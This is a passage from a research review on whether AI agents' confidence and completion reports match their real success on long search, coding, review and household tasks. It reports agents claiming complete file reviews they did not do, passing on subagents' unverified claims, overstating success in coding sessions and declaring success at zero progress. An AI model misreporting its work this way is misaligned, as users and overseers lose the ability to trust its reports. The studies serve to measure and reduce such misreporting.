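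Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify Francis L. Bartels from a description of a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors in the 1970s | 70% |
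| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters with a student who won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel laureate with the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates from Mfantsipim School | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

Confidence was lowest at step 4, just before the agent found the right person. The estimates at steps 1 and 2 were about a line of search that the agent soon gave up, so they were weak evidence of how the run would end. Conversely, an agent may be confident in a line of search that later fails.

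Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "try a different approach". They checked the method against 200 runs that people had labelled. Almost every switch it detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

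The correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could have caused both frequent switching and poor estimates, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups of similar difficulty, using GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp. On hard questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. It rose from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

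Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent is more likely to have found a page with the answer. The paper does not compare them with equally late steps in runs without a switch. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where the method detected no switch in most runs. Path switching probably explains part of the pattern, but these results cannot show how much.

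The outcome was partly predictable halfway through a run. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence, so the runs already contained evidence of failure that the agent's confidence did not reflect. At completion, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's assessments.

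These results affect when it makes sense to intervene. Li and colleagues compared two methods. One made an agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run, and the other restarted the task when its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three question sets. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method for reconsidering, had themselves found that reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

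### The same models on terminal tasks

Li and colleagues expected confidence to be more informative in tasks where actions have lasting effects. An agent can abandon a web search and start again because searching changes nothing, but a terminal command may delete a file or alter a program, and the agent then has to deal with the result in later steps. Li and colleagues tested three of their models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence.

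| Model | Deep research, halfway | Deep research, completion | Terminal, halfway | Terminal, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

Halfway through, all three models were better at ranking their terminal runs than their deep-research runs. They also switched approach less often in terminal runs, 50% of which had at least one detected switch, with an average of 2.1 switches. Both results fit the explanation, but the tasks differ in many other ways, including how quickly an agent learns that something has gone wrong.

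Lasting effects do not guarantee informative estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, separate agents that read unfinished coding runs mostly ranked them little better than chance. Li and colleagues compare only ranking on Terminal-Bench and do not report average confidence, so it is unknown whether the models were less overconfident there.

### Why searching may raise confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that search agents are more overconfident than agents that run code because a search engine returns results whether or not they contain the answer, while code that fails to run produces an error message.

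Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered in three set-ups: without tools, with a tool it was instructed to use, and with the tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to use that tool. The search questions came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and HotpotQA. The tasks with code came from the AIME mathematics competition and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. It includes only these questions so that differences in which questions the model missed in each set-up don't affect the comparison.

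| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code in every row. Training also made the model more accurate on all five sets. On Natural Questions, for example, it answered 43% correctly with search after training, up from 16% without tools. Some increase in overall confidence was therefore reasonable, but with search the model also became more confident in its wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose while confidence in wrong answers fell, so greater accuracy does not by itself make a model more confident when it is wrong.

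Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent may take the fact that it searched as evidence that its answer is sound. Retrieved pages often share words with the question without answering it, which can make weak evidence look relevant. An agent that runs code can detect some failures from error messages. But code can run without errors and still produce a wrong answer, which may be why the trained model remained about 87% to 89% confident in its wrong mathematics answers.

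All the search questions in the experiment were factual and all the code questions were mathematical, so the subject may have contributed to the difference. Confidence on mathematics also started at about 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise. Giving the same agent both tools on the same questions would be a cleaner test. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models became more confident while they repaired code, so access to error messages does not always prevent confidence from rising.

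Xuan and colleagues measured confidence only at the end of a run. If each search added a little unjustified confidence, overconfidence would grow with the number of searches. The first three steps of Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs fit that prediction, since confidence rose by 35 points while the success rate barely changed. Li and colleagues' much longer runs do not fit it, since confidence fell from 77% to 65%, but those agents were rating the usefulness of the next step. An agent that has already searched many times may expect less from one more search and still be too confident in its eventual answer.

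## Separating length from difficulty and from the end of a run

Overconfidence can grow from one step to the next even if the agent never changes its estimate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and puts its chance of success at 60% at every step. Sixty runs end at step 3, and 80% of them succeed. The other 40 continue, and 20% of them succeed. The 60% estimate is 4 percentage points too high at step 3, since 56 of the 100 runs succeed, and 40 points too high at step 4, since only 8 of the remaining 40 do.

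| Runs included | Number | Estimate | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, at step 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Runs that end at step 3, at step 1 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Runs that continue, at step 1 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Runs that continue, at step 4 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |

The estimates for the 40 long runs were 0.40 too high from the start. At step 1, the estimates for the short runs were too low, which offset most of this error in the average. Because of this survivor effect, a chart by step number would show the gap rising from 0.04 to 0.40 as the short runs ended.

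The late error still matters to anyone who asks the agent for an estimate at step 4, because that estimate is 40 points too high. The extra steps did not make the agent more optimistic, but it could have avoided the error by lowering its estimate after step 3, since its runs rarely succeed past that point.

### Following the same runs

Normalised progress removes the survivor effect. At 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's final length, the average in the example covers all 100 runs, so the success rate is always 56% and the gap stays at +0.04 unless stated confidence changes.

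This works only if every run has a step near each mark, so researchers may leave out very short runs. Li and colleagues tracked progress only in runs of at least 11 steps. This probably excluded many quick successes, which may explain the unusually low success rate in their calibration figures.

The table splits the change in the gap into its two parts. The last row comes from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), in which Ashutosh Hathidara recorded Qwen2.5-7B's confidence at every step of ALFWorld's simulated chores.

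| Experiment | Points compared | Change in estimate | Change in success rate | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, HotpotQA | Step 1 to step 3 | +0.35 | +0.02 | +0.33 |
| Lin and colleagues, HotpotQA | Step 3 to step 6 | −0.39 | −0.55 | +0.16 |
| Kaddour and colleagues, coding | 25% to 75% of the run | −0.20 to −0.41 | 0 | −0.20 to −0.41 |
| Li and colleagues, deep research | 50% to the end | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
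| Hathidara, ALFWorld | First three steps to all steps | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

Growing optimism explains the wider gap in only one row, the first three steps on HotpotQA. It also explains the rise in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested, because they kept finished runs in every average, which rules out the survivor effect. The survivor effect explains the wider gap in the later HotpotQA steps and in Hathidara's runs.

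Much of the disagreement over whether the gap grows therefore comes from which runs the researchers included. But stated confidence also rose in some experiments, fell in others and stayed flat in Hathidara's.

In Hathidara's data, the survivor effect accounts for the whole increase in the gap. If every failed run used all 30 steps allowed, the successful runs averaged about seven, so nearly all the late steps came from failed runs. Confidence did fall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.646 to 0.534, but its success rate fell further, from 0.289 to 0.112.

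### Long runs are often failing runs

On HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit. The success rates for the other lengths can be calculated from the number of runs and successes that Lin and colleagues report at each step.

| Final length | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 steps | 43 | 23 | 53% |
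| 3 steps | 201 | 155 | 77% |
| 4 steps | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| 5 steps | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 6 steps | 15 | 2 | 13% |

Two-step runs did worse than three-step runs, perhaps because the agent sometimes stopped before finding the second fact it needed. In many of the six-step runs, the agent never submitted an answer. Those runs were long because the agent was failing, so the low success rate of six-step runs is weak evidence of how length affects an agent.

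Task difficulty also affects length. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16.3 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 96.7% of the time. On the hardest type, it averaged 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Comparing its short runs with its long ones therefore largely means comparing different types of chore.

### What the step number alone can predict

If long runs usually fail, a count of steps can predict failure. Lin and colleagues built such a predictor by fitting a curve that converts the current step number into a probability of success. It uses no information about the task or the agent's work.

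On HotpotQA, this step counter had an AUROC of 0.562 and the agent's stated confidence had 0.591, a difference that was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step counter would have been a much better guide than stated confidence for deciding which runs to stop, with AUROCs of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Lin and colleagues also built a predictor that uses the run's final length. On HotpotQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645 and improved the Brier score from 0.228 to 0.204. But nobody can know at step 2 that a run will reach step 6. The final length also partly reveals the outcome, because runs often reach the limit when the agent cannot find an answer.

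In ALFWorld, a run's final length leaks its outcome almost completely, because successful runs finish early and failed ones continue towards the 50-step limit. Adding final length raised the AUROC for Llama by 0.217, bringing it close to 1. The same problem affects any study that uses final length to explain overconfidence.

### Four ways to compare confidence

Hathidara found a similar pattern in recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Hathidara first tried to predict success using only the step number and the amount of text the agent wrote at that step.

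The table gives the AUROC of that prediction and of the agent's confidence before and after training. For the last two columns, Hathidara subtracted the part of each estimate that step number and text length could predict.

| Environment | Step number and text length | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Untrained, after subtraction | Trained, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
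| ALFWorld | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Step number and text length predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments. The trained agent's confidence still contained some information after the subtraction, but the untrained agent's contained almost none. The WebShop figures are imprecise because they include only about 20 successful steps. The untrained agent's figures are somewhat low because it often left out its estimate, and Hathidara counted each missing estimate as 0.5.

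These recordings contain one run per task, so they cannot show whether the agent recognised an easy task or a run that was going well. For that, Hathidara had live agents attempt each of 128 new ALFWorld tasks several times and calculated the AUROC in four ways:

- The pooled comparison sets any step of a successful run against any step of a failed run. Confidence can score well because it reflects the difficulty of the task, the quality of the attempt or the position in the run.
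- The between-task comparison replaces each estimate with the agent's average confidence on that task, so it measures only whether the agent can tell easier tasks from harder ones.
- The within-task comparison sets successful attempts at a task against failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks.
- The depth-matched comparison also requires the two estimates to come from the same step number. Only the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one remains.

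The next table gives the results before training and the range across four versions of training. The last column shows the results of using only the step number, with earlier steps ranked as more likely to succeed.

| Comparison | Steps | Before training | After training | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.50 |
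| Between tasks | First three | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 | – |
| Within a task | All | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.50 |

The untrained agent has some ability to recognise its own failing attempts, though much less than its pooled score of 0.74 suggests. In the pooled comparison, the step number alone predicts failure better than the agent does. When attempts are compared at the same step of the same task, the agent scores 0.63.

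### What remained after training

Hathidara trained the agent by reinforcement learning. The reward for each estimate was 1 minus its squared error, as in the Brier score, so the agent got the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Each round of training used six attempts at each of four tasks.

The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and recognised them earlier in a run. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, its pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. An agent that Hathidara trained only to write its estimates in the required format did not clearly improve.

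After training, the agent was not clearly better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same ALFWorld task. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so few could have shown an improvement. In TextWorld, the agent improved in the first three steps, but not over the whole run. Hathidara could not rule out that the early improvement came from the agent stating its confidence more often.

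Training removed most of the overconfidence in ALFWorld. Average confidence over all steps fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare.

Training changed the growth in the gap much less. In one version, the trained agent's confidence averaged 0.19 in the first three steps, about equal to its success rate. Over all steps, its confidence averaged 0.16, but the fraction of steps from successful runs was only about 0.05. The gap rose from roughly zero to 0.11, compared with a rise of 0.14 before training. It rose by about as much in the other three versions. After training, the agent was much less confident overall but still did not lower its estimates enough as a run went on.

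### Low success rates and the hard–easy effect

People's confidence also tends to change little as their success rate falls, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When people cannot fully judge how hard a question is, their confidence changes less than their accuracy does, so they look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

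Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in language models. To vary difficulty alone, they gave 11 models a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probabilities came from US life tables.

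| Required accuracy | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +25 points |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −12 points |

The actual probability differed by 82 points between the two conditions, but stated confidence differed by only 46. Each question took a single answer, so the gap between stated confidence and actual probability changed by 36 points with no difference in the number of steps. If longer agent tasks have lower success rates, the hard–easy effect could widen the gap in the same way.

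Models varied greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as difficulty went from 0 to 1, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable chance of being right. The rise averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. For Claude Haiku 3 it was almost 1, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty.

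In this test, the required accuracy was an explicit clue to difficulty. Models may judge difficulty less well when the question does not make it obvious. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. It measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so a task does not count as longer when a model struggles with it. Success fell by 43 points (95% interval 29 to 58) from the shortest tasks to the longest, after adjustment for differences between families.

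If confidence responded to this fall as it did in the life-expectancy test, the gap would widen by about 7 points for the reasoning models and 32 points for the others. These estimates are rough because the tasks are so different, but they show that the gap could widen substantially on long tasks even if models had no special difficulty judging length. The longer tasks in *InteractiveWorld* may also have had harder individual steps, so the fall in success may not be due to length alone.

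### A design that would isolate length

To isolate length, researchers would need tasks that differ in number of steps but not in the difficulty of each step. They could build these from a pool of small operations, such as looking up a record and using it to update an account balance. Each operation would have to use the result of the previous one, or the task would be many short tasks in a row. Researchers would first measure how often the agent gets each operation right when that operation is the whole task.

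Separating length from difficulty would also require short tasks that are as likely to fail as the long ones. The figures below are based on the assumption that one failed step makes the whole run fail.

| Task set | Steps | Success per step | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, easy steps | 5 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Long, easy steps | 40 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Short, hard steps | 5 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

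A larger gap between confidence and success rate on the long tasks than on the short, easy ones would show that overconfidence grows with length, but the cause could be the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder tasks. Comparing the long tasks with the short, hard ones separates length from difficulty, because both sets have a 30% success rate. A larger gap on the long tasks would mean that the agent allows too little for the number of steps. Similar gaps would suggest that length matters only because it lowers the success rate.

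In practice, agents may recover from errors or become less accurate as the record grows, so researchers would have to adjust the hard steps until the measured success rates matched. With 400 runs in each set, the difference between two success rates near 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Researchers should ask for estimates before the run and after fixed numbers of required operations, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40. Unlike the agent's own step count, the number of required operations does not increase when the agent repeats an action. Each average should include every run, even those that have failed or stopped. Asking a separate copy of the agent at each point would prevent earlier estimates from influencing later ones. The step budget should grow in proportion to the task's length, so that long tasks do not fail because they leave fewer spare steps for recovering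 from mistakes.

Choosing the tasks is hard because adding steps often makes each step harder. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes this problem in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying a group across a river. A larger group requires more crossings, but it also adds constraints to check at every move. An experiment that varied group size would therefore mix the effects of length and difficulty.

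Published experiments each cover part of this design. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task varies the number of steps while keeping each operation simple, but it measures accuracy instead of confidence. *InteractiveWorld* fixes length in advance but has no self-estimates. Lin and colleagues use chains of unrelated questions, with steps of similar difficulty and a stated confidence for each answer, but every chain has four questions.

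Lin and colleagues also ran each set of chains in one shared conversation and in separate ones, which helps separate the effect of the number of steps from that of a growing conversation history. On mathematics problems, the model answered 78% of questions correctly in a shared conversation and 79% in separate ones, so the history made little difference to accuracy over four questions. A fairly cheap first test would be to repeat the comparison with 5, 20 and 80 questions and ask the model for the chance that it gets the whole chain right.

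## Completion reports checked against the work done

Outside experiments, agents rarely state a probability of success. They stop and tell the user that the work is done, and a user who has delegated a long task may have little other information about whether it succeeded. Researchers can check these completion reports against the agent's log or the state of its environment, but this comparison provides only indirect evidence of overconfidence.

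### What "done" can mean

An agent may falsely report success because it misjudged the state of the task, or because runs usually end with "done" and it ends every run that way. It may also give an account of its work that doesn't match its log. The report can be worded the same way in all three cases.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent can produce many false reports. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, would estimate a 60% chance of success on each if asked, and succeeds on six. If it ends every run with "done", its reported completion rate is 40 percentage points higher than its success rate, although its overconfidence gap is zero. By contrast, when Kaddour and colleagues asked for reviews of finished patches, the reviewing agent could express doubt by giving a lower number.

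### File reviews that leave files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a test suite called OverclaimBench to check whether agents read the files they were asked to review and whether their final reports were accurate about what they had read. This doesn't require guessing what an agent believed, and the result doesn't depend on the quality of the review.

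In each of the five scenarios, the agent's task is to write a one-page brief based on a large set of files. The researchers planted defects in some of the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off.

| Scenario | Files | Text in tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure set-up | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
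| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and every scenario fit within these models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

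The standard for coverage was lenient. A file counted as touched if the agent's tool output included a single line unique to that file. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final reports for those 774 incomplete runs with the record of which files the agent had touched. In 409 runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap. The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated its assessment eight times, it reached the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs.

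In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in full, but it had touched only 1. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true but misleading because it had touched only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 accurately reported a partial proof review, telling the user that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder.

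Losing count could explain some false claims. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 files and claimed to have read them all. An agent might overlook the 46 missing files in a long record of its own commands. But losing count is a poor explanation for a run that touched one file out of 240. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If false claims came mainly from overlooking a few files, agents with nearly complete reviews should have made them much more often.

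Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. A grader who sees only a convincing summary cannot tell whether the agent did the work, and may prefer a false claim of completeness to an honest admission that the work is unfinished. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Defects missed behind a claim of completeness

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file.

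| Coverage and final report | Chances to report a defect | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 342 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 650 | 273 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 1,237 | 720 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 478 | 367 | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, so falsely claiming a complete review does not in itself make the review worse. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. Whether the agent had seen the evidence mattered more. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tools' output had included every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

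The consequences for the user differ, though. Users have a reason to send the agent back or check the proofs some other way if they read that 113 remain unchecked, but not if they read that the review was complete.

### Whether misreporting rises with the number of files

The number of files is the closest these studies come to counting subgoals, because someone could check each file separately. But it measures breadth more than depth. By METR's reasoning about a thousand separate mathematics problems, reviewing 500 unrelated files is a short task done 500 times. The files here are not entirely unrelated, though, since an agent can find some of the planted defects only by connecting several files.

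OverclaimBench does not establish that misreporting rises with the number of files. Smyth and colleagues report that coverage and misleading reports both varied strongly between scenarios, but they did not test either against file count. Agents read the smallest share of the text in proof review and sprint planning, the scenarios with the most files. But proof review, which had 240 files and by far the most text, also had a higher share of runs in which the agent admitted a gap, so agents were not always less honest in larger reviews.

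Five scenarios with four different file counts would be weak evidence even if misreporting rose steadily from the smallest to the largest. The scenarios differ in subject, difficulty of defects and available shortcuts, such as a log in the proof review that discusses 96 of the proofs individually. They also rank differently by file count than by amount of text, since sprint planning has more than twice as many files as the proof review but about a third as much text.

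Misleading reports could become more common in larger reviews because more of those reviews would be incomplete, even if agents were just as likely to disclose gaps. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of touching each file, independently of the others. It would touch every file in 37% of 100-file reviews but only 0.5% of 519-file reviews. If it misled the user in 80% of its incomplete reviews at either size, the share of all reviews with a misleading report would rise from about 51% to 80%.

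### What delegation changed

Some agents can pass parts of a task to subagents, separate agents that do the work and return a summary. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents with three Claude models and three GPT models. They ran each scenario 20 times with instructions to use subagents and 20 times with instructions not to, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
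|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With delegation, a user was less likely to receive a misleading report because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent almost never said so, and admissions of incomplete work fell from 66 to 12.

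This may be partly because the coordinating agent does not see everything its subagents do. If a subagent skips ten files and reports its work as complete, the coordinator may repeat the claim without knowing it is false. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The incomplete reviews under the two instructions may also differ in other ways, since delegation probably prevented the most easily avoided gaps.

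Delegation also resembles shortening the task, because each subagent handles only some of the files. The improvement in coverage fits with agents leaving less undone when each has less to do. But using several agents also adds computation and working memory, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a smaller workload from that of more resources.

### Overstated success in real coding sessions

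OverclaimBench uses tasks designed to require thorough reading. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from ordinary software development. Their data come from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who worked on public code repositories and had agreed to have their sessions logged.

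Yang and colleagues looked for clear cases in conversations where a user challenged something the agent had reported and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. They classified 339 such claims from 258 cases, of which 235 claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

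The 69.3% is a share of admitted problems, not of all reports. It omits false claims that users never noticed or agents never conceded.

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of code changes awaiting approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded its work to the project's main repository, but the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. Its first correction also went to the wrong place. The agent then added a connection to the contributor's copy, uploaded the changes there and confirmed that the pull request could be merged.

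Most of the work in this case was real, and the tests had passed. The agent had not checked the last requirement, that the changes reach the pull request. In 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success, the agent likewise claimed that something was complete when a required part was missing or part of the problem remained. Another 71 promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition, and 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. (Two claims fell into more than one of these groups.)

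Tasks with more required parts give an agent more opportunities to make such mistakes. But Yang and colleagues do not break their results down by session length or number of requirements, so their data do not show that overstated success is more common in longer sessions.

They also checked a random sample of 435 work reports, chosen without regard to user complaints, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two figures do not conflict, because any false or unsupported claim, even a wrong count of to-do items, puts a report among the 37%.

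The share of reports with at least one false claim also depends on how many claims each report makes. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of being false, 27% of reports with three claims would contain a false one, and 72% of reports with twelve. Longer sessions probably produce reports with more claims, so a comparison of short and long sessions should also give the share of individual claims that are false.

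### Progress reports during a task

Final reports cannot show whether an agent would have claimed completion earlier in the run. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, collected reports throughout customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. The agent helps a simulated customer with a telephone problem. Wang and colleagues told it to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

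- it still needs information;
- it is ready to act;
- it has changed something but the task is unfinished;
- the task is complete.

The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated telephone system. Before the agent's first change, that state doesn't show whether the agent needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either label.

The table gives the share of correct labels for the three models whose accuracy fell most clearly during the unfinished part of the task.

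| Model | Before acting | Unfinished, first fifth | Unfinished, last fifth | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | 30.5% | 5.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 12.4% | 4.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 21.7% | 7.3% | 87.3% |

Progress reports therefore became less accurate as the work went on, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was even lower in runs with 15 or more reports. But most of the errors understated progress. In the five models that did worst in the unfinished part, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named a stage the task had already passed, and only 10% to 18% claimed completion too early.

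A similar pattern appears in tasks with more subgoals. In some tasks, several faults together stop picture messaging from working, while others involve a loss of service. Among runs with at least two labels in the unfinished part, all of those labels were wrong in 62% to 85% of picture-messaging runs, compared with 28% to 52% of loss-of-service runs, across the three models in the table. Having several faults to fix may make it harder to keep track of progress, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

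Wang and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence on subgoals in these studies, and they do not show overconfidence growing. An agent that keeps reporting "ready to act" after fixing two of four faults is wrong about its progress, but it is not claiming success. Wang and colleagues do not report separately, for each kind of task, how often agents overstated and understated their progress, so early claims of completion could still be more common when there are more faults.

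Some agents stopped too early. In a version of the benchmark without a simulated customer, one GPT model ended a task when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

An agent may also report that a task is complete because it has nothing left to do itself. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The same work remained, but the share of checkpoints with a false completion report rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. In many of these reports, the agents may have meant that their own part was complete, not the whole task. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so the comparison does not show whether removing the tool or reassigning the step mattered more.

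### False success at zero progress

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, found that agents in simulated houses tended to report success falsely when they were far from finished, rather than when they had almost finished and overlooked a detail. The agents saw through a camera and received no confirmation that an action had worked. They had to find objects, approach them, switch them on or move them, and then end the episode with a report. The 1,000 episodes covered eight kinds of task, with limits of 5 to 40 steps.

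Chen and colleagues scored progress from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target and the state of the object. For each of the ten models they analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when progress was exactly zero, meaning the agent had moved no closer to its target and made no relevant change. False reports were rare or absent when progress was above 0.75.

Such an agent may have badly misread the scene, or it may use "success" as a default way to end an episode. Chen and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Having the agent state its probability of success just before the report would help, because a low probability followed by "success" would suggest that it was using the word by default.

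Some models made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting anything in 201 of them, so its reports would understate how often it succeeded.

### Short and long tasks in the simulated houses

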